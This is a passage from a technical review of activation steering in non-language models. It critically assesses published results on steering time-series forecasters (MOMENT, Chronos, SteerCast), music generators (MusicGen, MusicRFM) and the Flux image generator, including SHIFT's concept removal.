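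Steering only one token did not produce the intended pattern. Using means instead of medians made no notable difference. MOMENT worked at a steering strength of λ = 1, while Chronos needed about 0.1. The researchers generally recommend values between 0.1 and 2, and warn that stronger steering can make the output meaningless.

The first two findings are to be expected if each contrast set contains only one wave. Each row of the matrix would then hold the piece of the wave for that position, so a single row couldn't produce the rest. The states would also be nearly identical, so their mean and median would nearly match. In that case, the matrix stores one particular wave and may not represent periodicity in general. Starting the waves at random points in their cycles would test this, because the rises and falls at each position would then largely cancel out. If the matrix still made a flat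 series periodic, that would be much better evidence that it represents the general concept.

The values of λ are hard to interpret because the additions at successive layers accumulate. If 24 layers otherwise passed their input on unchanged and the difference between the classes were the same at each layer, the additions would total 2.4 times that difference by the last layer at λ = 0.1, and 24 times at λ = 1.

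### Turning normal heartbeats into abnormal ones

The only test on real recordings used ECG5000, a dataset of electrocardiograms labelled as normal or abnormal. Wiliński and colleagues combined MOMENT with a support vector machine, a standard classifier, and computed a steering matrix from the median states of the two groups. They then steered 30 recordings that the classifier had correctly labelled as normal, and the classifier labelled all 30 steered versions as abnormal.

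Even with 30 successes in 30 trials, the true failure rate could be about 10%. A bigger problem is that the classifier presumably works on MOMENT's hidden states, which are what steering changes. Adding the difference between the two medians moves a typical normal state to the position of a typical abnormal one, so almost any reasonable classifier would then label it abnormal. The researchers don't report asking a cardiologist whether the steered electrocardiograms resemble a real heart problem, or steering with a random vector of the same size.

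### Why not add the trend to the forecast?

A user who wants a forecast to rise by two units a day can simply add 2t to it, where t is the time in days. This is exact, works with any model and needs no contrast set. A wave is just as easy to add. The evidence for steering trends and periods consists mostly of plots that start from flat lines, so it doesn't show that steering has any advantage over this arithmetic.

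Steering could be better than adding a straight line to the forecast when the trend affects the rest of the series. An airline that carries more passengers each year usually also has bigger summer peaks. Adding a line leaves the peaks the same height above the trend, whereas a steered model might enlarge them and might also widen its range of uncertainty. A flat series has no peaks to enlarge, so a fair test would steer the model on real seasonal series and compare the results with adding a line.

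Steering may be more useful for patterns with no simple formula, such as a stock market crash. Sanyal, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *time2time*, took hidden states from one period of the NASDAQ-100 share index and gave their mean and spread to the hidden states of another:

h′ = σ_crash·(h − μ_calm)/σ_calm + μ_crash

In the plots, forecasts after calm periods then showed a downturn, and the reverse operation made forecasts after a crash more stable. The method worked in both Chronos and Toto, a decoder-only forecaster.

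The Toto result is weaker than it seems. Each input covers 128 days and each patch covers 64, so there are only two hidden states per layer. Normalizing two different numbers by their mean and standard deviation always gives +1 and −1, so for each coordinate the formula keeps only which calm-period patch had the higher value. Where the crash's two patches have the same order, the formula reproduces the crash's own hidden states exactly. The model may therefore be forecasting largely from the crash data, which would make a downturn unsurprising. Chronos has a token for each day, so the formula keeps much more information from the calm period.

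Sanyal and colleagues also conclude that the models represent how severe a crash is, because the data from 2000 caused steeper declines in the forecasts than the data from 2008, and the data from 2020 caused milder ones. But the 2020 period runs until 6 June, by which time the index had regained its losses, so the milder forecast may reflect the recovery. For anyone who only needs crash scenarios, *Event Signature Transfer* (2026) describes a model-independent way to construct them from past events.

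### Sparse features in Chronos

Mishra trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Chronos-T5-Large, with 8,192 features at each of six places in the network. He set features to zero one at a time and measured the error of the probabilistic forecast with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The error increased in all 392 tests. He concludes that every tested feature matters to the forecast.

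A simpler explanation for many of these increases is that the SAE's imperfect reconstruction damages the forecast, as it did in robot policies. At the last encoder layer, removing any one of 200 features raised the CRPS by about 2.37, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 between features. Yet when Mishra removed them cumulatively, the CRPS barely changed, from 3.59 to 3.58. If each feature caused its own increase, removing all 200 should have raised the CRPS far more. A fixed increase in error from inserting the SAE would explain both results.

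The middle of the encoder is more promising. Removing the most important feature there raised the CRPS by 38.6, about 30 times the median, so reconstruction error can't fully explain the increase. Many of the labelled features in this layer respond to sudden upward shifts in level. Mishra only removed features and didn't amplify any, so his work identifies candidates for steering but doesn't show that they would work.

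### One direction or a new one for each series

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical Parameters*, provide the best test of whether a single direction is enough, using nine forecasters that include Chronos-2 and TimesFM 3. They generated pairs of histories with the same random noise and one different parameter, such as the slope. Because they also generated the futures, they knew how the forecast ought to change. With that correct change written as r and the model's actual change as q, both with their averages subtracted, the gain is

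g = (q·r) / (r·r)

A gain of 1 means the forecast moved by the right amount in the right direction. A gain of 0 means no useful response, and a negative gain means the forecast moved the wrong way.

The table gives their results for a linear trend. The first column compares a linear probe with an ideal observer who knows the formula. The second gives the gain relative to an ideal forecaster when the history becomes steeper, and the third gives the gain when the researchers edit the hidden state instead.

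| Model | Reading the slope | Steeper history | Edited hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| TimesFM 3 | 0.37 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Toto | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Moirai | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Sundial | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| Time-MoE | 1.00 | −0.45 | 0.52 |
| TTM-R2 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| Timer-XL | 1.00 | −0.82 | 0.90 |

How accurately a probe can read a trend from a model is not a reliable guide to how well the model forecasts that trend. In Timer-XL, a probe can read the slope almost perfectly, but a steeper history pushes the forecast in the wrong direction. TimesFM 3 forecasts trends very well, even though a linear probe can hardly read them.

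The edits in the last column vary with the input series, unlike an ordinary control vector, which is one fixed direction. For each training series, Yang and colleagues used the model's gradients to find an ideal edit, a small change to the hidden state that produces the correct forecast. They then trained a linear readout to predict the ideal edit for a new series from its hidden state. Across seven kinds of pattern and all nine models, the predicted edits had a median gain of 0.58. The average of the ideal edits, used as one fixed direction, had a median gain of 0.23, even though it was scaled to the ideal length for each series. The predicted edits did better in 56 of the 63 pairs of pattern and model.

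This supports Wiliński and colleagues' finding that changing hidden states can add a trend, but it is evidence against using fixed vectors. Periods were also harder to change than trends, with gains from 0.21 to 0.73 for the predicted edits. A difference of means might do better than the fixed direction that Yang and colleagues tried, but their other measurements give little reason to expect it. When only one parameter of a history changed, the change in the hidden state had a median cosine similarity of 0.028 with the edit needed for the forecast.

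They also found that 99.6% of the squared length of these natural changes lay in directions with no immediate effect on the forecast. A high share is expected, because a 16-step forecast can respond to at most 16 independent directions in a hidden state of 1,024 numbers. Even a random vector would have over 98% of its squared length in the remaining directions, on average.

Part of the difficulty may come from how forecasters are trained. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (*EIDOS*, 2026) trained a model to predict its own future hidden states as well as future values. When they gave it noisy waves of increasing frequency, a two-dimensional map of its hidden states arranged the waves by frequency, while the map for Chronos-2 broke into fragments. Such maps can distort distances, but if the hidden states are more orderly, a fixed direction could be useful for more series.

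### Steering to correct errors

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SteerCast*, use a different vector for each forecast and measure whether the forecasts become more accurate. For every history x in the training data, they run the model once with the real continuation attached and once with the model's own forecast attached, then subtract:

Δ = h(x, y_real) − h(x, y_forecast)

To make a new forecast, the method finds the most similar past histories, averages their vectors and adds the result at every layer and every step. The resulting vector represents how the model went wrong in similar situations. It doesn't correspond to a named property such as "trend", so a user can't choose which property to change.

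The tests covered three forecasters and ten datasets of real measurements, with each model first fine-tuned on each dataset. With a fixed history length, steering reduced the mean squared error in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, and by 5.1% on average. It also beat RAFT, a method that gives a forecaster the continuations of similar past series, by 2.7%. Steering took 12% more time than an ordinary forecast and needed about 5 GB of storage per dataset.

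As in the earlier study, steering in many places worked better than steering in one. On one set of electricity-transformer measurements, steering Time-MoE at all layers reduced its error from 0.407 to 0.394, while steering at a single layer reduced it only to between 0.402 and 0.406. The best steering strength was small, and increasing it fivefold made forecasts substantially worse.

SteerCast also adjusts the strength as it goes:

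α = b + max(0, m − cos(h, Δ))ᵖ

The push is stronger when the hidden state h points away from Δ, and falls to the minimum b once the two are well aligned. When Do and colleagues replaced α with the constant b, the error on the same data rose to 0.410, slightly worse than no steering. They think a constant push overcorrects over long forecasts. But α is never smaller than b, so their constant push was also weaker. Setting the constant to the average value of α would show whether the adjustment matters or a stronger push is enough.

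## Music generators

Several music generators turn sound into tokens and predict them one at a time, much as Chronos does with numbers. Software can measure the effect of steering on the tempo, pitch or brightness of a finished piece, as it can with predicted paths. A user may want a property to fade in or give way to another during a piece, which requires varying the steering strength over time.

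### Sound tokens and note tokens

MusicGen generates audio in three stages, as Koo, Wichern and colleagues (2024) describe in *SMITIN*. During training, an encoder called EnCodec compresses recordings into discrete tokens. A transformer learns to predict the next tokens from the earlier ones, and a decoder turns its predictions back into sound. Users can give the model a text description, a short clip to continue, or both. Properties such as speed and brightness exist only in patterns across many tokens.

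A symbolic music model outputs notes, which another program turns into sound. In the Multitrack Music Transformer, each event has six parts: type, beat, position within the beat, pitch, duration and instrument. An experimenter can therefore read the pitch of every note directly from the output.

Researchers first tested whether simple interpretability tools from language models work on MusicGen, as in *Exploring the inner mechanisms of large generative music models* (Vélez Vásquez, Pouw and colleagues, 2024). Control vectors followed soon after.

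### Tempo and brightness from prompts

The simplest method is the difference of means. In *Activation Patching for Interpretable Steering in Music Generation*, Facchiano, Strano and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 100 prompts each for fast, slow, bright and dark music. They ran the prompts through MusicGen-Melody and computed the vectors from the hidden states at the end of each prompt. This version of MusicGen places the text and sound tokens in one sequence, so a vector computed from text can steer sound.

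To choose a layer, they generated music from 50 neutral prompts while adding each layer's vector in turn, and found that layers 10 to 18 had the strongest effect. (The paper's title refers to activation patching, but that term usually means replacing hidden states from one run with those from another, not adding a vector.) They then took the vector from one layer, 16 for tempo and 10 for brightness, and added it at every layer. This worked better than giving each layer its own vector.

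The table gives their results on 50 new prompts at a steering strength of λ = 1.25. Brightness is the spectral centroid, the average frequency weighted by the energy at each frequency. The Fréchet audio distance is the audio version of the realism measure used for human movement, and lower values are better.

| Goal | Measure | Unsteered | Steered | Fréchet audio distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | Beats per minute | 134.5 | 85.9 | 6.76 |
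| Faster | Beats per minute | 134.5 | 176.0 | 4.64 |
| Brighter | Spectral centroid | 1,799 | 2,161 | 1.78 |
| Darker | Spectral centroid | 1,799 | 1,077 | 3.49 |

These changes are large and go in both directions. The usable range of λ is narrow, though, because the audio distance rises sharply above about 1.5. Ten prompts per group were enough for a clear change in brightness, and using more than about 25 helped little.

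The tempo vector probably changes more than tempo. One of the "slow" prompts describes a calm, soothing guitar tune and its "fast" counterpart describes a lively, uplifting one, but neither mentions speed. A vector made from such prompts should also make the music more energetic, which beats per minute don't measure. Facchiano and colleagues argue that steering allows finer control than prompting, but they don't report how much the tempo changes when a user just writes "fast" in the prompt.

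### Genre, with probe weights as the vector

Joe, M R and colleagues (2025), in *Genre Controlled Music Generation via Activation Steering*, took their directions from a linear probe. They trained it on the hidden states of MusicGen-small for ten-second clips of rock, classical, electronic music and jazz, with 900 clips of each. Their steering rule is

h ← (h + αr) / (1 + α)

where r is the probe's direction, with length one, and α is between 0.3 and 1. The division stops the hidden state from growing, but it also shrinks h, to half its length at α = 1. If hidden states are normally much longer than one, the shrinking changes them far more than r does. Applying the rule with r set to zero would show how much of the effect comes from the genre direction.

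CLAP, a model that measures how well audio matches a text label, scored the results. For three of four changes of genre, steering raised the score for the new genre more than prompting did. From jazz to rock, for example, steering raised it by 0.15 and prompting by 0.05. From electronic music to jazz, the score fell with both methods. The original electronic clips already scored about 0.34 for jazz, which is higher than the steered clips scored for the new genre in any of the other three cases. CLAP may therefore be bad at telling these two genres apart. CLAP scored each clip against only two labels. If the two scores add up to one, as they normally do in this setup, the old genre remained the more likely label on average even after steering.

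Twenty-four listeners compared steered clips with prompted ones and chose which blended two genres better. They chose the steered clip in 60% to 81% of comparisons, depending on the genres and on whether the listener was a trained musician. The question favoured steering, because steering started from music in the old genre, while Joe and colleagues' published prompts describe only the new one.

### Steering that monitors itself

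Koo and colleagues steered individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. The largest MusicGen has 48 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,536 in total. For every head, they trained a linear probe to detect an instrument such as drums, then used the probe's weights θ as a direction:

z ← z + α·w·σ·θ

Here z is the head's output and σ is its usual spread along θ. The weight w is between 0 and 1 and is larger for heads with more accurate probes.

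Researchers can easily build matched examples from studio recordings that store each instrument separately, by removing the drums and leaving everything else unchanged. Koo and colleagues instead made the positive examples for their steering experiments by adding a randomly chosen instrument track to an unrelated backing. Added drums would rarely fit the backing's beat, so a probe could partly learn to detect that mismatch.

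Steering at a constant strength made the music incoherent, so the method uses probes to adjust the strength. Every fifth step, the 16 most accurate probes estimate whether the instrument is present. If their median estimate reaches a threshold, steering stops. Below the threshold, steering is weaker when the median is higher. If the instrument disappears after steering has stopped, steering restarts at its initial strength.

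In the main test, MusicGen continued a three-second clip that lacked the instrument. The figures are averages for drums, bass, guitar and piano.

| Method | Time with instrument | Fréchet audio distance | Similarity to opening clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 7.4% | 0.319 | 0.916 |
| Prompt to add the instrument | 12.8% | 0.350 | 0.900 |
| Constant steering | 49.9% | 0.420 | 0.896 |
| Self-monitored steering | 23.3% | 0.336 | 0.913 |

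Self-monitored steering preserves the character of the music but adds the instrument less than half as often as constant steering does. Part of the difference arises because the first column counts the time the median estimate spends above the threshold, and self-monitored steering switches off at that same threshold. The scores also come from the same probes used for steering, although the probes' outputs correlated reasonably well with those of four separate instrument detectors (0.53 to 0.75 on average).

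The damage from constant steering may be hard to hear in short clips. Listeners rated the sound quality of ten-second continuations on a five-point scale, giving an average of 3.28 with constant steering, 3.34 with self-monitored steering and 3.35 without steering. These differences are within the margin of error. The gap between self-monitored and constant steering was larger for music generated from text prompts, at 3.80 against 3.55.

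The method worked with just one minute of examples. It added instruments more often than with the full dataset (31.0% versus 23.3%), probably because the probes were less confident, so the steering ran for longer.

### How recursive feature machines find a direction

A linear probe can miss a property that hidden states encode nonlinearly. In *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines*, Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025) present MusicRFM, which fits a more flexible predictor and then extracts a direction from it. They used synthetic clips that each isolate one element of music theory, such as a note or a type of chord. They ran the clips through MusicGen-large and averaged each layer's hidden states over the length of each clip.

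The next step is to train a predictor f to recognise, say, the note C from the averaged state x. They used kernel ridge regression, which makes predictions by comparing a new state with all the training states and can follow curved boundaries. For each clip, they computed the gradient gᵢ, the direction in which a small change to the state raises the prediction fastest. The gradients combine into a matrix:

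M = (1/n) · Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

The leading eigenvector q of M is the direction to which the predictor is most sensitive on average. The method then stretches the hidden states along the sensitive directions and fits a new predictor. The machine is called "recursive" because it repeats this process, for 15 rounds in total.

Suppose that hidden states have two numbers, and that the gradient is (3, 0) for half of the clips and (3, 1) for the rest. Then

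M = ½·[9, 0; 0, 0] + ½·[9, 3; 3, 1] = [9, 1.5; 1.5, 0.5]

with semicolons separating the rows. The leading eigenvector is about (0.99, 0.17), with an eigenvalue of 9.26, compared with 0.24 for the other direction. Stretching therefore makes the first coordinate dominate the next round. The sign of q is arbitrary, as it is in principal component analysis.

At run time, MusicRFM adds q to the hidden state like any other control vector. The table shows how often a separate set of recursive feature machines detected the intended property in the music. The steering strength was 0.60, the highest tested.

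| Property | Chance | Prompt only | Steering only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 8.3% | 43.6% | 82.4% | 95.2% |
| Chord types | 25.0% | 26.7% | 34.4% | 34.7% |
| Intervals | 8.3% | 10.4% | 22.3% | 24.5% |
| Scales | 14.3% | 19.0% | 17.6% | 23.0% |
| Chord progressions | 5.3% | 6.5% | 11.4% | 12.9% |
| Time signatures | 12.5% | 13.9% | 24.5% | 26.7% |

Only notes respond strongly to steering. Steering fails for scales, although recursive feature machines identify them in synthetic clips with 96% accuracy. A linear probe reaches only 16%, barely above chance. The information about scales is present, but apparently not along one direction, and steering adds only one. This can't fully explain the weak results, because a linear probe recognises chord types with 83% accuracy, yet steering raises their score only from 25% to 34%.

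Measurements of the sound itself support the result for notes. The intended note was the strongest pitch in 66% of steered pieces, 36% of prompted pieces, and 85% of pieces that were both steered and prompted. For tempo, Zhao and colleagues found that beat detectors missed differences between "fast" and "slow" music, so they counted how often new sounds began. By this measure, steering slowed the music much more than a prompt did (18.7 new sounds per second against 25.0) but sped it up only slightly more (31.7 against 30.6).

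### The cost to the prompt and the sound

The abstract reports that accuracy for notes rose from 0.23 to 0.82 while adherence to the text prompt stayed within about 0.02 of the unsteered model. The 0.23 was measured at the weakest steering strength, not without steering. At the strength that gives 0.82, the CLAP score for adherence is 0.303, compared with 0.332 for unsteered music, a drop of nearly 0.03. At the next lower strength, the score drops by only 0.014, but accuracy is 0.68. The gain in accuracy is still worth the loss of adherence. Steering time signatures degrades the music more, since the strongest steering lowers the CLAP score to 0.264 and moves the audio almost three times as far from unsteered music as it does for notes.

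Steering too many layers is a large part of the problem. In a separate test on notes, pushing equally at all 48 layers and at every step gave 96% accuracy but halved the CLAP score to 0.155. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave each layer a weight based on how well its probe performs:

w = w₀·s^(1/κ)

where s is the probe's score, rescaled so that the worst layer has 0 and the best has 1. They call this exponential weighting, but with their preferred κ of 0.95 the exponent is 1.05, and a layer halfway up the scale receives 0.48 of the full push instead of 0.50. In effect, this is a straight line. Plain linear weighting performed almost as well, and both were clearly better than equal weights. Audio diffusion models also seem to concentrate musical concepts in a few layers, according to Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026), in *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*,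 though steering them raises the further question of when to push during denoising.

MusicRFM also applies the push at a random 30% of steps. With equal weights on all layers, this brought the CLAP score back up to 0.306 and lowered accuracy to 70%. Skipping 70% of the pushes makes the average push 70% weaker, so the randomness itself may not matter. A comparison with a push of 30% strength at every step would test this.

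Twelve listeners rated the clips with a single score that covered both sound quality and how well the clips followed the intended control. Averaged over four properties, the scores were 57 for unsteered clips, 68 for clips steered equally at all layers, and 73 for clips steered with the full method.

### Changing the strength over time

A fixed push treats the beginning and end of a piece alike. MusicRFM can instead multiply it by a schedule φ(t), where t counts generation steps:

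η(t) = η₀·w·φ(t)

A linear fade over 1,500 steps uses φ(t) = 1 − t/1500. An exponential fade uses φ(t) = 0.998ᵗ, which halves the steering strength roughly every 350 steps. Other schedules rise gradually or oscillate. To move from one note to another, Zhao and colleagues faded out the first note's vector while fading in the second's.

In the plots, the probe's confidence in each note follows the schedule closely. If these readings came from the steered hidden states, the match is partly automatic, as it probably was with MOMENT's heartbeat classifier. Measuring pitch in the audio second by second would show whether the notes themselves follow the schedule.

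The harm from steering depends on the schedule. The CLAP score was 0.312 with the exponential fade, 0.257 with the linear fade and 0.227 with a linear rise. The exponential fade does less harm partly because its average strength is lower. The linear fade and rise have the same average strength, so the difference between their scores suggests that steering late in a piece does more harm than steering early. Applying two vectors at once gave even lower scores, between 0.13 and 0.21 for pairs of notes, chords and intervals.

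### When a small push disappears

Two properties can also interfere because their vectors overlap. In *Closing the Loop*, Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues (2026) report a cosine similarity of up to 0.81 between the difference-of-means vectors for higher pitch and longer notes in the Multitrack Music Transformer. *Latent Space Disentanglement via Activation Steering for Interpretable Attribute Control* (2026) also describes this overlap as a persistent difficulty.

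Sparse autoencoders are one way to separate such properties. Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, used them to look for musical concepts in MusicGen. Prokopiou and colleagues trained one that converts the 512 numbers of a hidden state into 4,096 features, keeps the 128 largest and sets the rest to zero. To steer, they add λv to the features and again keep only the 128 largest before decoding.

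The second selection creates a threshold. Suppose a code has four features, the selection keeps the largest two, and the current values are (5, 3, 0, 0). The control vector v = (0, 0, 4, 0) should activate the third feature. At λ = 0.5, the values become (5, 3, 2, 0), but the selection deletes the 2, so the vector has no effect. Once λ exceeds 0.75, the third feature is larger than 3, and the selection keeps it instead of the second. A user who raises λ gradually therefore hears no change at first and then an abrupt one.

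Their solution is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, the kind of feedback that Babu and colleagues tried on robots. The error e(t) is the difference between a target level and the current average of the 32 features that matter most for v. The steering strength is

λ(t) = K_p·e(t) + K_i·I(t−1) + K_d·(e(t) − e(t−1))

where I is the running total of past errors, up to a limit. The first term responds to the present error, and the last dampens sudden changes. The middle term gets the push over the threshold. With the settings for pitch, K_p = 1 and K_i = 0.05, a constant error of 0.5 gives a strength of 0.5 + 0.025t. In the example with four features, it passes 0.75 after ten steps, whereas the first term alone would stay at 0.5 indefinitely.

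The table compares the controller with a constant λ of 3.0.

| Goal | Unsteered | Constant | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pitch (semitones) | 68.8 | 72.3 | 72.7 |
| Lower pitch (semitones) | 67.9 | 44.9 | 44.0 |
| Longer notes (ticks) | 8.0 | 22.2 | 18.9 |
| Shorter notes (ticks) | 7.7 | 3.4 | 4.2 |

Both methods lower the pitch by about two octaves but raise it by only about four semitones. Prokopiou and colleagues report that the controller needs 62–67% less intervention, meaning that its average λ was about 1.15 for pitch and 1.0 for duration, instead of 3.0. These percentages don't measure how much the music changed or how much computing time steering took.

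The saving also depends on the choice of 3.0 for the comparison. When steering toward longer notes, a constant λ of 1.0 gave 21.2 ticks, more than the controller achieved with the same average λ. It also kept 91% of notes within a musical scale, compared with 85% for the controller. The controller's advantage is a smooth start, which a constant λ can't provide.

The evidence that the controller makes music sound better than constant steering does is mixed. Its music was about 5% closer to real music on the Fréchet music distance, but no listeners compared the two methods. When steering toward higher pitch, a combined measure of lost musical structure was 0.45 with the controller and 0.64 with constant steering. This difference could easily be chance, because the paper's other tests of the same controller settings gave values from 0.07 to 3.54.

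The controller can also steer a piece away from its opening and then back. In one test, the pitch of high-pitched pieces fell from about 81 to 44 semitones and then recovered to 68, compared with 59 when steering stopped after the fall. A constant vector that switches sign at the right moment might do as well, but Prokopiou and colleagues didn't try one. Their controller monitors features inside the network. A symbolic model outputs the pitch of every note, so comparing the average pitch of recent notes with the desired pitch would give more direct feedback.

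### Where a model represents harmony

Pitch and duration are explicit in a symbolic model's tokens, but harmony depends on how notes combine. *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable* (Silberschein, Wei and Rott Shaham, 2026) uses cadences from Bach's chorales to study harmony in Aria, a transformer that generates notes. In these cadences, a tense chord on the fifth note of the scale usually resolves to the home chord on the first. Lowering one note of the tense chord by a semitone changes what should follow. In chorales in major keys, this edit reduced resolutions to the home chord from 87.5% to 51.4%.

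To find where the change takes effect, the researchers replaced the last token's hidden state in the original run with the one from the edited run, one layer at a time. This had little effect in layers 0 to 5 and an increasing effect from layer 6 onwards. Part of the increase is inevitable in layers close to the output, as it was in the robot policy π0.5. The small effect in early layers may mean only that attention had not yet carried information about the altered note to the last token.

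Linear probes classified chorales as major or minor with up to 82% accuracy around layers 8 and 9. Accuracy for the exact key began to rise only at layer 10 and reached 65.5% at layer 15. Silberschein and colleagues then steered with the difference between the probe weights for two keys. They chose the steering strength that had the greatest effect, so their steering results are somewhat optimistic.

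Without steering, 81% of the major-key cadences resolved to the home chord. Steering towards the minor key with the same home note, such as from C major to C minor, made 57% resolve to the minor home chord. Adding the vector at layer 12 alone worked about as well. Steering towards the minor key that shares the same notes, such as from C major to A minor, made only 32% resolve to that key's home chord. Silberschein and colleagues think this is harder because the probes often confuse such pairs of keys. Neither intervention produced many malformed notes, though steering towards the minor key with the same home note raised the Fréchet distance from Bach's chorales from 80 to 107.

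A general vector from major to minor was much less precise. It roughly halved the number of resolutions to the home chord but spread the rest over many other chords. This may be because "minor" doesn't specify which minor key. The vector comes from chorales in many keys, so it doesn't encode keeping the same home note, and there are several reasonable ways to make a cadence "more minor".

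## Image and video generators

Most recent image and video generators are diffusion transformers, like the models that animate human bodies from text. They build their output over many steps, so steering one requires choosing the steps at which to add the vector, as well as the layer and the strength. Image and video generators also accept ordinary prompts, so contrast sets are as easy to write as they are for a chatbot.

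### Removing noise step by step

An autoencoder first compresses each image into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and the transformer treats patches of this grid as tokens. During training, the model receives a mixture of a real latent x₀ and random noise ε:

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε

Here t is the noise level, from 0 to 1. The model learns to predict the velocity v = ε − x₀, which points from the clean latent towards the noise. To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise at t = 1 and repeatedly moves the other way:

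x ← x − Δt·v

Suppose one number in the latent starts at −1 and should end at 2. The correct velocity is −3, so four equal steps take the number through −0.25, 0.5 and 1.25 to 2. A real model can't predict the final image exactly at the start, so it makes a new prediction at every step. Early steps settle the layout, and later ones add detail.

The whole network runs again at each denoising step, so a hidden state is identified by its layer, token position and step. Adding a control vector at an early step changes the latent that all later steps start from, while adding one at the last step can only make small changes to a nearly finished picture.

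Researchers found directions with visible meaning in image generators before diffusion transformers existed. Generative adversarial networks turn a random code into an image in a single pass, and moving the code along certain directions made the pictured face smile or turn. In 2023, Kwon, Jeong and Uh found similar directions inside diffusion models that used an older design, the U-Net.

### Removing a concept from an image

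In *SHIFT*, Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov steer Flux.1, an image generator with 12 billion parameters, mainly to keep unwanted things out of its pictures. They use Flux.1[dev], which they run for 28 steps, and Flux.1[schnell], a distilled version that needs only 4.

Each contrast pair consists of a prompt without the concept and the same prompt with it, such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style". Generation starts from the same noise for both prompts, so the noise doesn't contribute to the difference. The researchers used 20 pairs for an object or a style and 135 for nudity.

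The first 19 blocks of Flux.1 keep text tokens and image tokens in separate streams, which exchange information through attention. SHIFT steers the text stream. For every block, denoising step and token position, it computes a difference of means and scales it to length one. It subtracts this vector to remove a concept or adds it to introduce one, then restores each hidden state to its original length. It also steers a single embedding that summarises the whole prompt, though this has little effect alone.

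SHIFT keeps a separate vector for each of 512 token positions, so it resembles the steering matrix for time-series models more than a single control vector. The separate vectors seem to make steering more effective. The researchers tried to remove the cartoon dog Snoopy from images with a variant that steered the output of attention. They then used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text, to measure how closely the images still matched the word "Snoopy". Separate vectors lowered the score from 28.3 to 15.9, while one vector averaged over all positions lowered it only to 22.8.

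The steering strength also varies:

α = γ·η·c

The base strength γ is fixed. The factor c measures how similar the prompt is to the concept's name, with a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit that is usually 0.15. The factor η rises when a linear classifier detects the concept in the current hidden states. For an unrelated prompt, c is zero and block steering switches off. This happened for 44% to 77% of ordinary captions, depending on the concept, which helps explain why ordinary images lose so little quality.

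The prompt-based gate does more than filter keywords. Only 72 of the 4,703 prompts in the nudity test mention nudity in any form, and on the others, steering Flux.1[dev] reduced detections of exposed body parts by about 73%. Vectors made for "Snoopy" also worked on prompts that asked for "Charlie Brown's dog".

### Where to add the vectors

SHIFT adds its vectors to a block's output instead of to the update that the block computes. A block receives X and adds an update R, so its output is X + R. A single contrast pair shows why SHIFT uses the output, with ⁻ marking values from the starting prompt and ⁺ marking values from the target prompt. Correcting only the update turns X⁻ + R⁻ into X⁻ + R⁺, which still lacks the difference between X⁺ and X⁻ that built up before this block. Adding the difference between the outputs gives exactly X⁺ + R⁺.

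This argument works for a single block, but SHIFT steers all 19. If the first correction put both streams exactly on target, the next block would produce its own target output without correction, and a second full correction would overshoot. In practice, the resulting states depend on the tuned strength.

The experiment is more convincing than the algebra. Without steering, Flux.1[schnell] produced 612 detections of exposed body parts. With the gate off, steering block outputs reduced this to 85, while steering attention outputs reduced it to 97. Steering block outputs also did less damage to ordinary images, raising the Fréchet distance from 31.6 to 32.3, compared with 34.5 for attention outputs.

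### Results and side effects

The table compares the gated version of SHIFT with three methods that change the model's weights. Concept Ablation and EraseAnything retrain the model, while Unified Concept Editing calculates new weights directly. The numbers are counts of exposed body parts detected.

| Method | Flux.1[schnell] | Flux.1[dev] |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 612 | 605 |
| Concept Ablation | 342 | 344 |
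| Unified Concept Editing | 364 | 173 |
| EraseAnything | 408 | 199 |
| SHIFT | 105 | 152 |

SHIFT clearly leads on the distilled model, but it narrowly beats Unified Concept Editing on Flux.1[dev]. The totals also include feet, armpits and bellies. If only breasts and genitals count, SHIFT reduces detections on the distilled model from 200 to 34.

Vectors computed on Flux.1[schnell] worked almost as well in Flux.1[dev] as vectors computed on Flux.1[dev] itself, with 156 detections compared with 152. Since one model is a distilled version of the other, their steering directions should be largely similar.

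Control vectors have more trouble removing small objects without changing the rest of the picture. At the strongest setting, people still wore glasses in 52% of images, down from 93%. Raising the strength from 10 to 30 also increased a measure of visual change outside the target area from 0.27 to 0.54, averaged over glasses, hats and smiles.

SHIFT can remove seven categories of harmful content at once, including hate, violence and self-harm, which reduced the share of images that a classifier flagged as inappropriate from 41% to 14%. But six of the category vectors point in similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.81 and 0.96, so they are not very specific to their categories.

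That direction may represent harmful content in general. It may also partly reflect the prompts' wording, because every category used the same 135 sentences with a comma and a few extra words at the end. The Snoopy vector points in a different direction, but its prompts used "with" instead of a comma. Adding a harmless word such as "gardening" to the same 135 sentences would show how much of the similarity comes from the wording.

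### Which steps matter

The researchers varied the steps at which they steered Flux.1[schnell] and again measured how well the images matched "Snoopy".

| Steering | CLIP score for "Snoopy" |
|---|---|
| None | 28.0 |
| Summary embedding only | 26.5 |
| Steps 3 and 4 | 26.5 |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 18.8 |
| All steps, reusing the vectors from step 1 | 18.7 |
| All steps, with new vectors for each step | 18.7 |

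The rows for individual steps apparently include the steered summary embedding. If so, steering the blocks at steps 3 and 4 added nothing, because steering the summary embedding alone gives the same score.

The reused first-step vectors seem to work throughout denoising because the text stream has almost no influence on the image at later steps, so a vector that is wrong for those steps has little effect. In an analysis cited by Konovalova and colleagues, text-stream features account for 89.9% of the effect on the output at the first step and 5.4% at the last. Konovalova and colleagues instead attribute the vectors' success to temporal invariance, meaning that the concept keeps the same direction throughout denoising, but they also measured drift in the directions at later steps.

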